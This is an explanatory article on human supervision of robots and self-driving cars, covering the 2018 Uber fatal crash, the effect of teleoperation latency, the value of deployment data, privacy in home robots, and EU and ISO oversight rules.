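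| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar first detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
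| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

The software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had encountered such pedestrians.

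Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would cause violent braking, and they relied on the operator to act during it. But the system did not alert her when the pause began. It was also not designed to brake hard to soften a collision that full braking could no longer prevent. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

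The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The average takeover time across studies, 2.72 seconds, falls within that range, so even an attentive operator might have had little time to spare.

Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing one. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two people per car to one. Uber removed this layer of supervision because a tablet had made it easier to log events, not because the car had been shown to need less watching.

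When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking active, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. Most of these changes would work for other robots too. A human operator is a much better safeguard when the robot can brake automatically for hazards the operator misses and someone checks that the operator is paying attention.

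### Supervision over a network

Network latency delays both the video a remote supervisor sees and the commands the robot receives. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) measured the effect in 180 simulated drives at about 30 kilometres per hour, in which a car had to stay in its lane using only delayed video. With a one-way video delay of 150 milliseconds, the car completed every route. At 225 milliseconds, it completed fewer than half, because it kept steering for a position it had already left and began to swing from side to side. Delaying the commands as well made the failures worse.

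An automatic controller did the steering, which made the tests repeatable, but they don't show how people would cope with the delay. A person may anticipate it and slow down. Still, the abrupt drop suggests that a connection can seem adequate until control fails.

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked robotaxi companies how long communication between their cars and remote staff is delayed. Waymo reported one-way averages of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 milliseconds to return. Nearly all these staff only advise the car, and no research has established how much delay makes advice dangerous. Delay matters most at Tesla, because its staff can drive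 the car, but Tesla gave no figure.

Handing control to a remote operator is much easier if the robot stops first. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) expect the operator to take over a vehicle that has already reached a safe state, probably a standstill. But a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil, or a humanoid halfway up a staircase, may have no equally safe way to stop.

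### Does deployment produce useful data?

Many companies accept the cost of supervising robots because they expect the resulting data to justify it. Understanding AI describes this hope as a flywheel, in which robots good enough to do useful work generate training data, the data makes them better, and better robots get more work. The company with the best robots would then extend its lead.

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Chris Paxton (2026) doubts that most deployments work this way. A robot usually has to succeed in 97% to 99.9% of attempts before anyone will pay for it. The easiest way to reach that rate is to constrain the task, for example by always presenting the same part in the same position. But data from a constrained task does little to help the robot learn the next one.

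His second objection is that good policies rarely fail in informative ways. He cites a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts, whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. He considers this impressive but slow. Collecting 100 failures takes about 1,020 attempts at a 90.2% success rate, 5,000 at 98%, and 100,000 at 99.9%. Many of those failures will also be repeats, and the policy may need many examples of a rare case before it learns to handle it.

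Self-driving is the most favourable case for collecting robot data, because the single task is valuable enough to justify collecting data on it indefinitely. Even so, Paxton notes that Tesla's millions of miles of ordinary driving were not enough to produce a driverless car, and the company later collected data on human interventions in supervised robotaxis.

Mirchandani and colleagues' experiments on autonomous data collection support part of his argument, since extra recordings of tasks a policy could already do improved it only modestly. But he doesn't count the evidence of safety that deployment can provide. A thousand uneventful hours may be evidence that a policy is safe even if it learns nothing from them, provided the developer doesn't change the policy during that time.

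Paxton makes an exception for homes, which supply a steady stream of new objects, layouts and requests. Companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics can have a person take over remotely when the robot can't do something, so each unfamiliar chore provides a demonstration. He still calls this an "excruciating, difficult way" to collect data. It is also expensive. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, NEO's monthly fee of $499 would pay for about 50 minutes of an operator's time a day, leaving nothing to cover the cost of the robot. The business depends on the policy taking over most of the work from operators fairly soon.

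### Strangers in the home

Homes are valuable for training because they vary, but that variety consists largely of details of people's private lives. A remote operator needs to see the room to avoid breaking things or hurting someone, so the video captures the same private details as recordings from wearable cameras.

When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it said that owners would have to approve remote sessions and could blur people and mark areas as off limits. These controls help protect privacy, but blurring conflicts with safety because an operator may not notice that a blurred child is reaching for the stove. Keeping the robot out of a bedroom interferes with safety much less, because the operator doesn't need to see a room that the robot never enters.

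Restrictions on operators also don't cover everyone who later handles the recordings. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that workers who labelled images for training had shared such pictures online. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the pictures came from test robots whose users had agreed to send data, but agreeing to help train a robot is very different from agreeing to have such pictures shared online. A company could reduce the risk by discarding video of sessions in which nothing new happened. By Paxton's argument, it would lose little useful training data. It would lose some evidence about safety, though it could still keep the logs of forces and stops.

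### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article sets no reaction time, maximum network delay or number of robots per person. A company could therefore install a working stop button that the supervisor can't press in time, although it would then be hard to call the oversight effective.

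These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Under the political agreement behind the amendment, machinery was to meet its AI requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the Act, so for many robots Article 14 may serve mainly as a model. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules.

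The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a function that keeps a remote supervisor informed and lets them stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position.

The regulation covers machines that keep learning after sale, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. Learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess that function. A robot that learns its policy but has conventional force limits might not need this assessment.

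Later updates can also trigger new duties. If someone changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, and this creates a new hazard that requires significant new protection, that person takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance. Both laws favor developers who can specify in advance what a robot will learn, which is easier for a robot that refines its grip on one type of bottle than for one that learns new chores from its owner.

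ISO 10218 is a technical standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the complete installation, including installations where people share the robot's workspace. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One permitted approach is to keep a minimum distance between the person and the robot. This distance must cover how far both move before the robot has stopped, plus safety margins.

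If a person walks towards the kitchen robot at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value, and the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, the automatic system needs about 1.3 metres of separation, excluding margins. The remote supervisor needs about 9.4 metres, which is longer than most kitchens. A factory can provide that much room or install a fence. ISO 10218 does not cover household robots, but other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, apply to some of the machines that work closest to people.
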